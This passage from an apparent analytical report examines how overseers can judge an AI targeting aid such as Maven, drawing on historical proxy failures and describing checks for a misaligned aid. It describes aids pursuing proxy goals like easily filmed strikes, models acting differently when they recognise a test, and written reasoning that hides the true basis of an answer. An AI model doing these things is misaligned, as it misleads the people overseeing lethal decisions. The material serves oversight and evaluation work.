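CAST enrolled 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. Researchers gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of 10 months. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), although a doctor who counted only extra beats would have thought the drugs were working. Their risk of dying from a disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, was 3.6 times as high.

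When an overseer applies Prentice's test, the aid's recommendation takes the place of the treatment. In the invented launcher example, first reports fail the test badly under the same assumptions as before about which reports are true.

| Out of 100 strikes | Sound aid (tunnel mouths) | Misaligned aid (vehicles in the open) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as "launcher destroyed" | 30 | 90 |
| Launchers really destroyed among those | 30 (100%) | 18 (20%) |
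| Not reported as destroyed | 70 | 10 |
| Launchers really destroyed among those | 10 (14%) | 0 (0%) |

A report of success raises the chance of a real kill from 14% to 100% for the sound aid and from 0% to 20% for the other. An overseer who studied only one aid could reasonably conclude that the reports are informative. But a reported kill is five times as likely to be real if the sound aid chose the site, so the reports can't be used to compare the two.

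Few proxies pass the test in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers it important as a concept but of limited use in practice. A proxy can also pass for one treatment and fail for another, so one that worked for last year's version of an aid may not work for this year's. A failure in one setting doesn't always carry over to another either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far when they applied CAST's result to people with heart conditions that the trial had not covered.

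An overseer can still use the test to look for weaknesses in a signal by asking whether the aid could improve the signal without improving the outcome, or change the outcome without changing the signal.

### Checking crews' claims against photographs in 1941

The most direct early signal comes from having someone outside the striking unit examine a sample of the strikes and compare the findings with the reports.

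Early in the Second World War, British bomber crews attacked Germany at night and reported their own results. According to the Royal Air Force's history of its operational research, reconnaissance photographs showed some oil plants undamaged and working after Bomber Command had claimed to put them out of action. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, asked for an inquiry. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compared crews' claims with 633 photographs that bombers had taken on night raids in June and July 1941. His findings, known as the Butt Report, came out on 18 August.

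| Aircraft recorded as attacking their target | Share that came within five miles of it |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| Over French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Over Germany | 1 in 4 |
| Over the Ruhr, an industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Under a full moon | 2 in 5 |
| With no moon | 1 in 15 |

(The Royal Air Force history gives the overall result as "about a quarter", which matches Butt's figure for Germany alone.)

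Even these figures overstate the crews' accuracy. A circle with a radius of five miles covers more than 75 square miles, which means many of the crews counted as successful would have bombed open country. The table also leaves out aircraft that set off but never claimed an attack. Counting those, only about 22% of the bombers got within five miles of the target.

Senior officers raised objections, some of them reasonable. Butt himself noted that nearly half the photographs had not been taken at the moment of bombing. Air Vice-Marshal Robert Saundby, a senior officer at Bomber Command, pointed out that the weather had been unusually bad and that the photographs covered only about 10% of sorties. He also suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, but Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command the following year, later wrote that the cameras went to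 the best crews.

This disagreement matters more than the size of the sample. With about 600 photographs, chance alone would move a result of one in three by only about four percentage points either way, or somewhat more because crews on the same raid shared the same weather. But if commanders chose who carried a camera, Butt's figure could be wrong by much more, and nobody can now tell in which direction. Even if Saundby was right and crews without cameras did twice as well, about 37% of all claims would still have been false, which is enough to support Butt's warning.

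Sir Richard Peirse, who then led Bomber Command, doubted that such inaccurate bombing could have caused the damage "known to have been achieved". His argument depended on the damage estimates, which the working oil plants gave good reason to doubt. Peirse had made a similar estimate himself in October 1940, when he judged that one in three of the aircraft he sent to nearer targets attacked the right target, and one in five of those he sent further. Yet in July 1941 his crews still had orders to hit railway targets at night. Butt's photographs led Churchill to ask for action, which Peirse's estimate had not done.

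Navigators' logs also supported Butt's findings. Bomber Command's new research section examined logs from 178 sorties in 1941 and found that on 61% of the sorties the navigator had never established the aircraft's position.

An overseer of a decision aid can avoid the argument about cameras by choosing at random which strikes to check. The overseer should keep the selection secret until after the strikes, so that nobody takes special care over the ones that will be checked. Some of the chosen strikes will be impossible to inspect, and the overseer should record them as unknown instead of replacing them with easier ones. If inspectors reach 70 of 100 chosen strikes and find 7 wrong targets, the true number among the 100 is between 7 and 37. Replacing the missing 30 with strikes beside a road would make the range look narrower, but the results of the original 30 would still be unknown.

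Even a random sample can mislead if the check doesn't measure the outcome. Butt's photographs showed where an aircraft was but not what its bombs hit.

### When several sources agree

If an overseer can't send anyone to inspect a site, a second source may support the first report. How much this helps depends on whether the two sources could be wrong independently of each other.

Suppose half of all sites have a launcher, and each source reports a launcher at 80% of the sites that have one and at 20% of those that don't.

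| Sources reporting a launcher | Chance that a launcher is there |
|---|---|
| One | 80% |
| Two, independent | 94% |
| Three, independent | 98% |
| Two, but the second copies the first half the time | 86% |
| Two, but the second always copies the first | 80% |

Copying also makes sources agree more often, so a very high rate of agreement should worry an overseer. Two independent sources as accurate as these would agree at 68% of sites. If they agree at 95%, either each is right about 97% of the time, much more often than assumed, or they are not independent.

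Sources of evidence often share a database or a label, as the parts of Maven that suggest targets and assess damage might. They can also share a type of sensor. If a drone and a satellite both detect heat, one heated decoy can fool them both, even though they are separate machines with separate operators. In Kosovo, the second source for some pilots' claims was only the flash of their own bombs.

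Bomber Command's analysts had a better mix of sources. They reconstructed raids from crews' reports, photographs taken at the moment of bombing, and daylight pictures of the damage. Cloud that hid the target from a crew would usually spoil the night photograph too, but not a daylight picture taken on a clear morning later that week. Each source also provided different information: crews reported what they had dropped and when, the night photographs showed where the aircraft had been, and the daylight pictures showed what had burned.

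Readers can miss that public estimates share a source. Early in the Iran war, several publications gave similar figures for Iran's launcher losses. JINSA's *Iran’s Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (2026) put them at about 75%, CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* at 70%, and NDTV's *Iran’s Missile War* (2026) at 70–79%. The Institute for the Study of War's *The War in Iran* reported 260 to 290 launchers lost out of 410 to 440, or roughly 65%. But CSIS and the Institute for the Study of War both relied on the Israeli military, so their figures count as one source. American intelligence agencies, a separate source, later gave a lower figure.

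An overseer can count the independent sources by tracing each one back to the person or sensor that observed the target. Having the second analyst judge the picture before seeing the aid's label also helps and takes little effort.

### Iranian missile launches in March 2026

An enemy's behaviour is appealing as evidence because it doesn't depend on the attacker's own reports. If strikes are destroying launchers, fewer missiles should arrive, and people in the cities under attack can count them.

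The number did fall quickly. The approximate figures below come from All Israel News' *Pace of Iranian missile strikes plummets* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post.

| Date | Missiles fired at Israel |
|---|---|
| 28 February | 90–100 |
| 1 March | 65 |
| 2 March | 25 |
| 3 March, by evening | 20 |
| 7 March | 12 |

That is a fall of nearly 90% in a week. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) reports that attacks on the United Arab Emirates also declined in the first two weeks, and treats the decline as a sign that strikes had degraded Iran's ability to retaliate. JINSA likewise attributed Iran's smaller attacks mainly to its loss of launchers.

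Lost launchers can't explain the whole fall in Iran's fire. On 7 March, Iran was firing about an eighth as much as on the first day. Israeli officials were claiming then that they had destroyed 75% of its launchers, which would leave a quarter. Even if that claim was right, each remaining launcher was firing about half as often as on the first day. The opening attack may have been unusually large, but the remaining launchers were also firing less often than on the second day.

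Jewish Insider (2026) reported that Iran's launches rose 70% on one Wednesday in March, from 27 to 46, after four days of decline. Iran is very unlikely to have gained 70% more launchers overnight, so it almost certainly could have fired more on the Tuesday. Either it was holding missiles back or its units had trouble coordinating.

There is evidence for several other causes. Experts cited by RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, said that Iran was suffering real losses but also saving its remaining missiles and choosing targets more carefully. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Israeli intelligence believed that missile crews were deserting and refusing orders. CSIS raised the possibility that command had broken down. Crews may also have spent more time hiding from aircraft, as Iraqi Scud crews probably did in 1991.

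Losses and saving therefore both seem to have contributed, but the public evidence is too thin to say how much each did. Later events make a near-total loss of capacity look unlikely. JINSA had projected that by 7 March Iran would have only 40 to 340 of its roughly 2,000 medium-range missiles left. But DW's *How well armed is Iran, and can it replenish missiles?* (2026) reported on 25 March that missiles were still hitting Israel and the Gulf states. After the ceasefire of 8 April, The New Arab's *Battered but not broken* (2026) reported that much of the arsenal had survived. In May, Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026) reported that the exchange of fire had never truly stopped. The projection could still be roughly right if most of the surviving missiles were short-range.

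Fewer launches also don't always mean less damage. RFE/RL reported that the share of missiles getting through had risen. A 5% hit rate with 100 missiles produces five hits, the same number as a 20% hit rate with 25.

Even with an accurate launch count, analysts could learn almost nothing about a particular decision aid. In the launcher example, after 20 strikes the enemy has only about four more launchers out of 100 if the misaligned aid chose the strikes than if the sound aid did. Iran's launches, by comparison, could change by 70% in a day. By the fourteenth day of the real war, the United States and Israel had together struck more than 15,000 targets, so any effect of one aid's choices would be mixed with the effects of thousands of other strikes.

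The signal works much better for catching extreme claims. If reports list every launcher as destroyed and missiles keep landing, some of the reports are wrong. A fall in launches can't confirm the reports, because the enemy may be holding fire.

### Counting targets struck and enemy dead

Running totals, such as the figure of 15,000 targets, are the easiest signal to collect and come up in almost every briefing. That figure measures how hard the two air forces worked. A strike on a lorry adds as much to it as a strike on a launcher, so a sound aid and a misaligned one would have the same total if they recommended the same number of strikes.

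In Vietnam, the American command relied heavily on another total, the enemy body count. It couldn't invade North Vietnam, so it hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history of the war, describes how officers inflated the count. The command pressed units hard to report high numbers, and an officer who didn't could lose the chance of promotion. Some officers counted dead civilians as soldiers, and others invented figures.

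Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded in the Gulf War, led a battalion in Vietnam. He recalled that when he told headquarters after a battle that he didn't know the body count, they told him to make one up. Eventually he would say 250 to end the conversation. The command then added 35 losses for every 100 reported bodies, to account for wounded men who would die later or never fight again, so an invented count of 250 became about 338 losses.

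War on the Rocks quotes Joe Galloway, a reporter who covered the Vietnam War, as saying that using body counts to measure success pushed "otherwise honorable men" to become liars. Body counts could also hide a disaster, because a unit that killed more civilians would look more successful if officers recorded them as soldiers. Type Investigations (2008) reports that the Army's Ninth Infantry Division claimed more than 10,800 enemy dead in Operation Speedy Express, which ran from December 1968 to May 1969 in the crowded Mekong Delta. State Department officials had feared that sending so many troops there would make it impossible to limit civilian deaths.

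Yet the overall estimate of enemy losses may not have been too high. According to *The War in Numbers*, fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where American or South Vietnamese troops could count them. Many died from bombing, artillery fire or disease, and the uncounted dead at least roughly balanced the invented ones. The United States claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers were killed from 1965 to 1972, and Vietnam later gave its own losses for the war as 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. A total can therefore be about right even though the reports behind it are often false, so an accurate total doesn't show an overseer which recommendations worked.

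Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem. Once people are rewarded for raising a number, it becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to measure.

A decision aid can be misaligned without reporting anything false. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. A Vietnamese naval officer recalled that patrols then went where fishing boats were crowded together, instead of where they were more likely to find the enemy. In an invented example, a patrol can search 40 boats a day in a crowded bay, where one in 1,000 carries weapons, or 5 a day on a quiet coast, where one in 50 does. Patrolling the bay would produce eight times as many searches but find only 40% as many boats carrying weapons. A decision aid trained to maximise searches would still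 choose the bay.

Commanders can also want a number to be low. In 1967, American intelligence officers in Vietnam found that they had been seriously underestimating enemy strength. They had told the press that the total was 297,000, and their chief told them that headquarters would not accept a higher one. That October the command stopped counting militias and political staff, and the total fell from 295,840 to 235,852. The command estimated that 55,744 North Vietnamese regular troops were in the South at the end of January 1968, when the Tet Offensive began. By July it admitted that the true figure had been 93,501.

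An outsider could have noticed two warning signs. The estimate for political staff stayed at exactly 39,175 from January 1966 until October 1967, which is hardly possible for a number that anyone was updating. The total then fell in October, when what it included also changed. An overseer can check a decision aid's record for both signs without knowing any outcomes.

Gaps in data collection can also make a total look better than it should. American and South Vietnamese officials rated how firmly the government controlled each hamlet. But the government sometimes didn't recognise a community as a hamlet if the enemy controlled it completely, so the ratings left out some of the worst cases.

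The newest figures deserve particular caution. President Johnson sometimes received a count of the previous day's American deaths that included only those already reported to the office in Saigon, and he probably didn't realise how incomplete it was. A decision aid's failures may also surface later than its successes, which would make its most recent week nearly always look better than it was.

### Where each signal breaks down

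Five conditions account for most of these failures: the enemy controls what the overseer sees, several signals come from one source, someone gains from a high score, people collect evidence only where it is easy to get, or circumstances have changed since anyone last checked the signal against real outcomes.

| Signal | Enemy control | Shared source | Reward for a high score | Selective collection | Changed circumstances |
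|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check of a random sample | A good decoy fools the inspector too | The inspector starts from the aid's label | Units take extra care over strikes they expect someone to check | Inspectors replace strikes they can't reach with easier ones | The sample covers an older version of the aid or older enemy tactics |
| Agreement between sources | One heated decoy fools every heat sensor | Two sources repeat one observation | Analysts who get credit for confirmed targets stop looking for doubts | Staff seek a second source only for strikes that look successful | Sources that used to be separate now share a database |
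| Enemy behaviour | The enemy saves missiles, or fires more to look strong | Several reports repeat one military's launch count | Officials choose the starting date that gives the largest fall | The count covers attacks on only one country | The enemy repairs launchers or digs them out |
| Running totals | The enemy carries off its dead or puts out decoys | Two units report the same kill | Officers invent results, or chase whatever raises the count | Nobody counts where it is dangerous to go | Someone changes what the total includes |

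## Judging the aid early by its own answers

Decoys and shared databases can make battlefield evidence unreliable, but an enemy has much less control over an aid's answers to an overseer's questions. Five checks use only those answers, the data behind them or the software's internal activity, so an overseer can run them before any strike. None would pass Prentice's test for replacing the outcome, because an aid could do well on all five and still recommend strikes that achieve nothing.

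Much of the research behind these checks concerns language models, such as the one in Maven, rather than whole military systems.

### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the overseer picks a case where the truth is already known and gives the aid only the evidence available before the strike. The main advantage is speed. In the running example, 60 verified outcomes took 33 days to arrive, whereas an aid could work through 60 such cases in an afternoon.

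The cases can come from past operations, or someone can plant an object for the aid to find. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes an exercise in late 2020 in which soldiers and Marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. That was a sensible first trial, but in a war the aid would need to identify such a tank as a decoy.

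Public test results for Maven are few and old. About a week into its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with roughly 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and Air Force Times later cited, put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60% and human analysts' at 84%. These were different tests, so the lower figure may not mean the software got worse. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that commanders now get satellite images within minutes, with targets already detected, instead of waiting hours for the images alone. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), which reported the speech, gives no accuracy figure, and no figure newer than the 60% appears to be public.

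An accuracy figure can mislead if the test cases don't resemble those in the field. In an invented example, an image model correctly labels 90% of launchers and 90% of other vehicles. In a test with equal numbers of each, 90% of its launcher labels are right. On a road with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, it labels 18 launchers correctly and mislabels 98 other vehicles as launchers, so only about 16% of its launcher labels are right.

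Recognising vehicles tests the aid's skill. To test its goal, the overseer needs cases where a sound aid and a misaligned one would choose differently, such as the choice between Site A and Site B. Each case should state the chances outright, so that a wrong choice can't be blamed on a weak image model. If a sound aid picks the better site in 90% of such cases and a misaligned one in 10%, each wrong choice multiplies the score in Wald's test by nine, so two in a row are enough to withdraw the aid.

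Testers have to suspect a particular wrong goal before they can write test cases that would reveal it. Cases that contrast real kills with reported kills would miss an aid that favours targets near a road, or whatever else its training happened to reward.

**Language models on military decisions.** In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. They replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with general descriptions, and specialists in military law marked the legal limits that applied to each. Models small enough to run on a field device broke those limits in nearly 70% of cases. All the models did much worse when information was missing and when they were compressed to fit small hardware. The effect of compression is a good reason to test the exact version in use rather than the full-sized original.

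Li and colleagues also tried to remove scenarios that the models had memorized. They gave each model the beginning of a scenario and discarded the scenario if the model's continuation closely matched the historical record. A second check needs a model's internal probabilities, so they could run it only on models whose developers publish them. The other models may therefore still have been tested on some scenarios they had memorized.

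Drinkall (2025) points out in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that many military decisions have no settled right answer, so he counted answers that were clearly wrong. In 90 simulated crises, all three models he tested chose to strike civilian objects, at rates ranging from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Newer models have since replaced these general-purpose ones, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how a military version would behave. But the method is useful for overseeing a decision aid, because an overseer who can't say which of two depots to strike first can still say that the aid shouldn't have picked a hospital.

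**Cases the aid can recognise.** An aid that has memorised a famous battle can give the right answer without any skill. Language models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may do so more often than the company believes. Test cases are harder to spot if they are mixed in with ordinary work and use the same format. However, a fictional launcher in a live system could end up on a real strike list, so there must be a reliable way to block it before then. An aid trained on the test cases will pass them, so the overseer should also keep some cases from the developers.

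### Forecasts that resolve soon

An aid that estimates the chance that a launcher is at a site can also estimate the chance that a convoy will cross a river by noon tomorrow. The overseer can collect many such forecasts, wait a day and score them without a strike.

An aid is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it forecasts, so about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance will happen. The other common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Here are five invented forecasts.

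| By noon tomorrow | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The convoy crosses the river | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The radar switches on | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| The lorry leaves the depot | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Crews clear the tunnel mouth | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| The bridge closes | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 0.51, so the Brier score is 0.51 ÷ 5, or about 0.10. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Five forecasts are far too few to judge an aid, but an aid that makes 100 a day would soon supply enough.

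In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. If it gave 90% in every case, its Brier score was about 0.61, much worse than guessing. If it had always given 25% instead, it would have scored 0.19. An overseer who found this out could have started treating "90%" as "25%" without waiting for anyone to retrain the software.

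Good calibration alone isn't enough. If missiles arrive on 30% of nights, an aid that forecasts 30% every night is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding when to take shelter. Its Brier score of 0.21 is barely better than guessing, so it helps to check both calibration and the Brier score.

General-purpose AI forecasting has improved quickly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. But a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. An overseer therefore can't assume that a particular aid forecasts well just because the best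 bots do.

Skill at forecasting days ahead may not carry over to forecasting months ahead, either. An aid could predict exactly when convoys will cross a river and still be unable to predict whether destroying the bridge would shorten the war. Checking its long-range forecasts means waiting months, which is the delay the overseer was trying to avoid.

A good forecaster may also have the wrong goal. The misaligned aid in the launcher example has excellent estimates and would pass this check easily. It could even beat the sound aid if the overseer scored both on predicting whether each strike's first report would read "launcher destroyed". Suppose both are perfectly calibrated. The misaligned aid forecasts 90% for strikes in the open and scores 0.09, while the sound one forecasts 30% for tunnel mouths and scores 0.21, where lower is better. The misaligned aid scores better only because its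 strikes are easier to predict. A fair comparison gives both aids the same questions and uses questions that don't depend on the striking unit's reports.

### Consistency between related answers

An overseer doesn't have to wait even a day to find out whether an aid's answers fit together. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that a launcher is at Site A and a 50% chance that a strike would destroy a launcher there. The chance that a strike on Site A destroys a launcher must then be 40%:

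chance it is there × chance of destroying it, if it is there = chance that a strike destroys a launcher

If someone asks for that last figure separately and the aid answers 60%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten rules of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured each inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. A forecaster that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores 0.01, which they counted as a failure. One that gives 89% and 1% also misses a total of 100% by ten points, but it scores about 0.06 because their formula gives small errors more weight near certainty.

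Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on forecasters built from eight language models and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores. Most of the forecasters answered about 5,000 sets of related questions. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. For one rule about conditional probabilities, like the one above, the correlation exceeded 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Consistency on some other rules was a poor guide to accuracy. The models date from 2024, and the researchers left out forecasters that did worse than guessing. They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that will resolve in 2028, which can then be used to test whether the link holds over a longer period.

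Goodhart's law applies to consistency too. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to make them agree. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment but not on the others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. A newer paper, *Position* (2026), argues for training language models to be self-consistent. That training might make them better in other ways, but it would probably make consistency weaker evidence of skill.

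An aid can also be consistently wrong. In the launcher example, the aid with the stale record gives estimates that all agree with one another, even though the launcher left last month.

The check is better at finding a wrong goal when the overseer compares the aid's estimates with its recommendation. Site A is the better target by the misaligned aid's own estimates, yet the aid recommends Site B. The overseer can also present the same site twice, changing only whether a drone could film the wreck. If the site moves far up the list when it is easy to film, the aid may be pursuing good footage, though some movement is reasonable because commanders want to know what a strike did. Both versions work only if the aid's answers match the estimates that its ranking uses, which isn't guaranteed when a language model answers the questions and a different program does the ranking.

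### Dates, sources and stated reasons

For each recommendation, the overseer can ask which records and images the aid relied on, who made the observations, and when. This check might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. The school building was once inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) show that a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. If the record behind the strike predated the wall, it was about a decade old or more. The school also had its own website.

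The date on a record may be later than the date when someone last observed the site. For example, if staff copied an old entry into a new database last week, the entry may carry last week's date. The overseer should ask for the date of the last direct observation and treat an entry without one as old. This check can find bad data, but it can't reveal whether the aid has the wrong goal.

A language model can also give reasons for its recommendation. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This written reasoning can differ from how the model reached its answer.

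The overseer can test a stated reason by changing the fact that the aid called decisive and asking again. *Position* describes a version of this test, which is another check for consistency. Suppose an aid recommends Site B "because a drone saw a launcher there this morning", and the overseer removes the sighting from the file. If the aid still recommends Site B with equal confidence, and nothing else in the file indicates a launcher there, the sighting was probably not the reason for the recommendation.

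Researchers also test reasoning by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models gave substantially more faithful accounts than models without such training, but it used only one kind of hint.

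How far an aid's written reasoning can be trusted seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but that a model can also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. The working behind a complicated flight plan may therefore be more trustworthy than three fluent sentences about why a vehicle is a launcher. Li and colleagues found that models broke fewer legal limits when they had to reason in writing first. That is a good reason to ask for written reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the stated reasons were the real ones.

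How much an overseer can learn from explanations that never mention a wrong goal depends on how likely an aid with that goal would be to mention it. Suppose an aid that favours sites that are easy to film has a 20% chance of mentioning this in each explanation. The chance that 20 explanations in a row all leave it out is about 1%, so finding no mention would be evidence that the aid doesn't favour such sites. If the chance of a mention is 5%, the chance that all 20 leave it out rises to 36%. These figures assume that each explanation is independent of the rest. An aid whose training rewarded convincing answers might never mention footage, in which case reading more explanations wouldn't help.

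Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend it alongside other methods, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor reasoning could be fragile, and there are now signs that it is shrinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), also expects that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

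### Activity inside the model

If the written reasoning leaves something out, it may still show up in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes while working on an answer. People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers build tools to interpret them. Some tools flag particular patterns, and others turn the numbers into text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the second kind, built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes the model's activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. After training, the reconstructions captured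 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

The tool helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language. An overseer of a decision aid would likewise want separate evidence to confirm a cause that a description suggests.

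In a test closer to the overseer's problem, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool found the root cause more often than agents using other methods, and some succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. Of the five checks, this one provides the best evidence that an investigator can find a wrong goal without knowing it in advance. But the test covered only one model with one planted fault, and finding an accidental fault in a military system could be much harder.

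The descriptions can also include false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. An overseer who read "launcher under the bridge" in such a description should treat it as a reason to check what the aid was given about the bridge, not as proof that the aid had found a launcher.

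Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools like these on deployed models, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has shifted from trying to explain models completely towards tools that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

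An alarm from such a monitor would be much more informative than silence. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who works on DeepMind's team, is optimistic that these methods can demonstrate misalignment, but says that "failure to do so tells us little". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and that the monitor raises an alarm for 20% of misaligned aids and 2% of aligned ones. An alarm would then raise the chance of misalignment to about 34%, while silence would lower it only to about 4%.

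Access to the model's activations is another obstacle. The ordinary interface shows only text, so an overseer who relies on it would need help from the developer or whoever runs the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also build their tool from copies of the model they want to study, so when the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, any such tool trained on Claude would have needed replacing too.

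### Which faults each check can find

The launcher example had three possible faults behind the same bad recommendation. The table shows which of them each check could expose.

| Check | Stale record | Weak image model | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer test: identify the vehicle | No, because the test supplies its own pictures | Yes | No |
| Known-answer test: choose a site, given the true chances | No | No | Yes, if the wrong goal leads to a different choice |
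| Short-range forecasts | Yes, if the forecasts use the same records | Yes, if they use the same image model | No |
| Consistency among estimates | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| Consistency between estimates and recommendation | No | No | Yes, if the ranking uses those estimates |
| Dates and sources | Yes | No | No |
| Changing the stated reason | No | No | Sometimes |
| Activity inside the model | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |

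The checks that produce a clear score, such as picture tests and Brier scores, mostly measure skill. A misaligned aid with good estimates would do very well on them, so an overseer who averaged all the results into one grade could rate it highly. It is safer to keep the checks for a wrong goal separate and to investigate any failure on them, however good the other scores are.

Passing several of these checks is also weaker evidence than it seems if the same language model produced all the answers, because the answers could share an error.

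These results apply to the version of the aid that the overseer tested. When a new version arrives, the overseer has to start waiting again for strike outcomes, but can repeat most of these checks that same day. If the old and new versions choose different sites in the same test cases, the overseer knows to look at those cases first.

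## Limiting use until results arrive, and using late results

Even if an aid does well on tests of its answers, the overseer has to decide how far to rely on it until strike results arrive, and what would change that decision. The overseer also has to decide who will judge the results and what records they will need.

### Capping the strikes that await results

A cap limits how many of the aid's recommendations commanders may act on before anyone has verified the results. To set the cap, the overseer starts from the number of wrong strikes that would be tolerable if the aid were faulty.

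Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer could tolerate 30. The aid got 6 of 60 known-answer cases wrong, so its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. Results take 30 days, and assessors verify every strike. At an error rate of 20%, 30 wrong strikes correspond to 150 strikes in all. Wald's test needs about 60 verified outcomes, on average, to expose an aid that is wrong 20% of the time instead of 10%. That leaves 90 strikes that can still be awaiting results when the 60th result comes in:

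strikes awaiting results = (30 ÷ 0.2) − 60 = 90

daily limit = 90 ÷ 30 days = 3

At three strikes a day, the 60th strike takes place on day 20 and its result arrives on day 50. By then aircraft have made 150 strikes, about 30 of them wrong. (A sound aid would have caused about 15 of those anyway.)

| Change to the example | Strikes that may await results | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 3 |
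| Results take 10 days instead of 30 | 90 | 9 |
| Overseer tolerates 60 wrong strikes instead of 30 | 240 | 8 |
| Aid may be wrong 40% of the time instead of 20% | 66 | 2 |
| Aid may be wrong 15% of the time instead of 20% | None | None |

A milder fault is harder to detect, which explains the odd-looking last row. Exposing it takes about 217 verified outcomes, and about 33 of those strikes would be wrong, already more than the maximum of 30. Checking only a small share of strikes causes the same problem. If 2% are checked, as in the earlier example, about 600 strikes would be wrong before the test ended, and no daily limit can bring that down to 30.

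Capping the number of strikes awaiting results is safer than capping the number of strikes per day. If results start taking 60 days, a cap of 90 automatically slows the aid to one or two strikes a day. Each strike counts toward the cap until someone assesses it, so commanders who want more strikes have a reason to send a drone back to look. They also have a reason to approve results hastily, so someone else should approve them.

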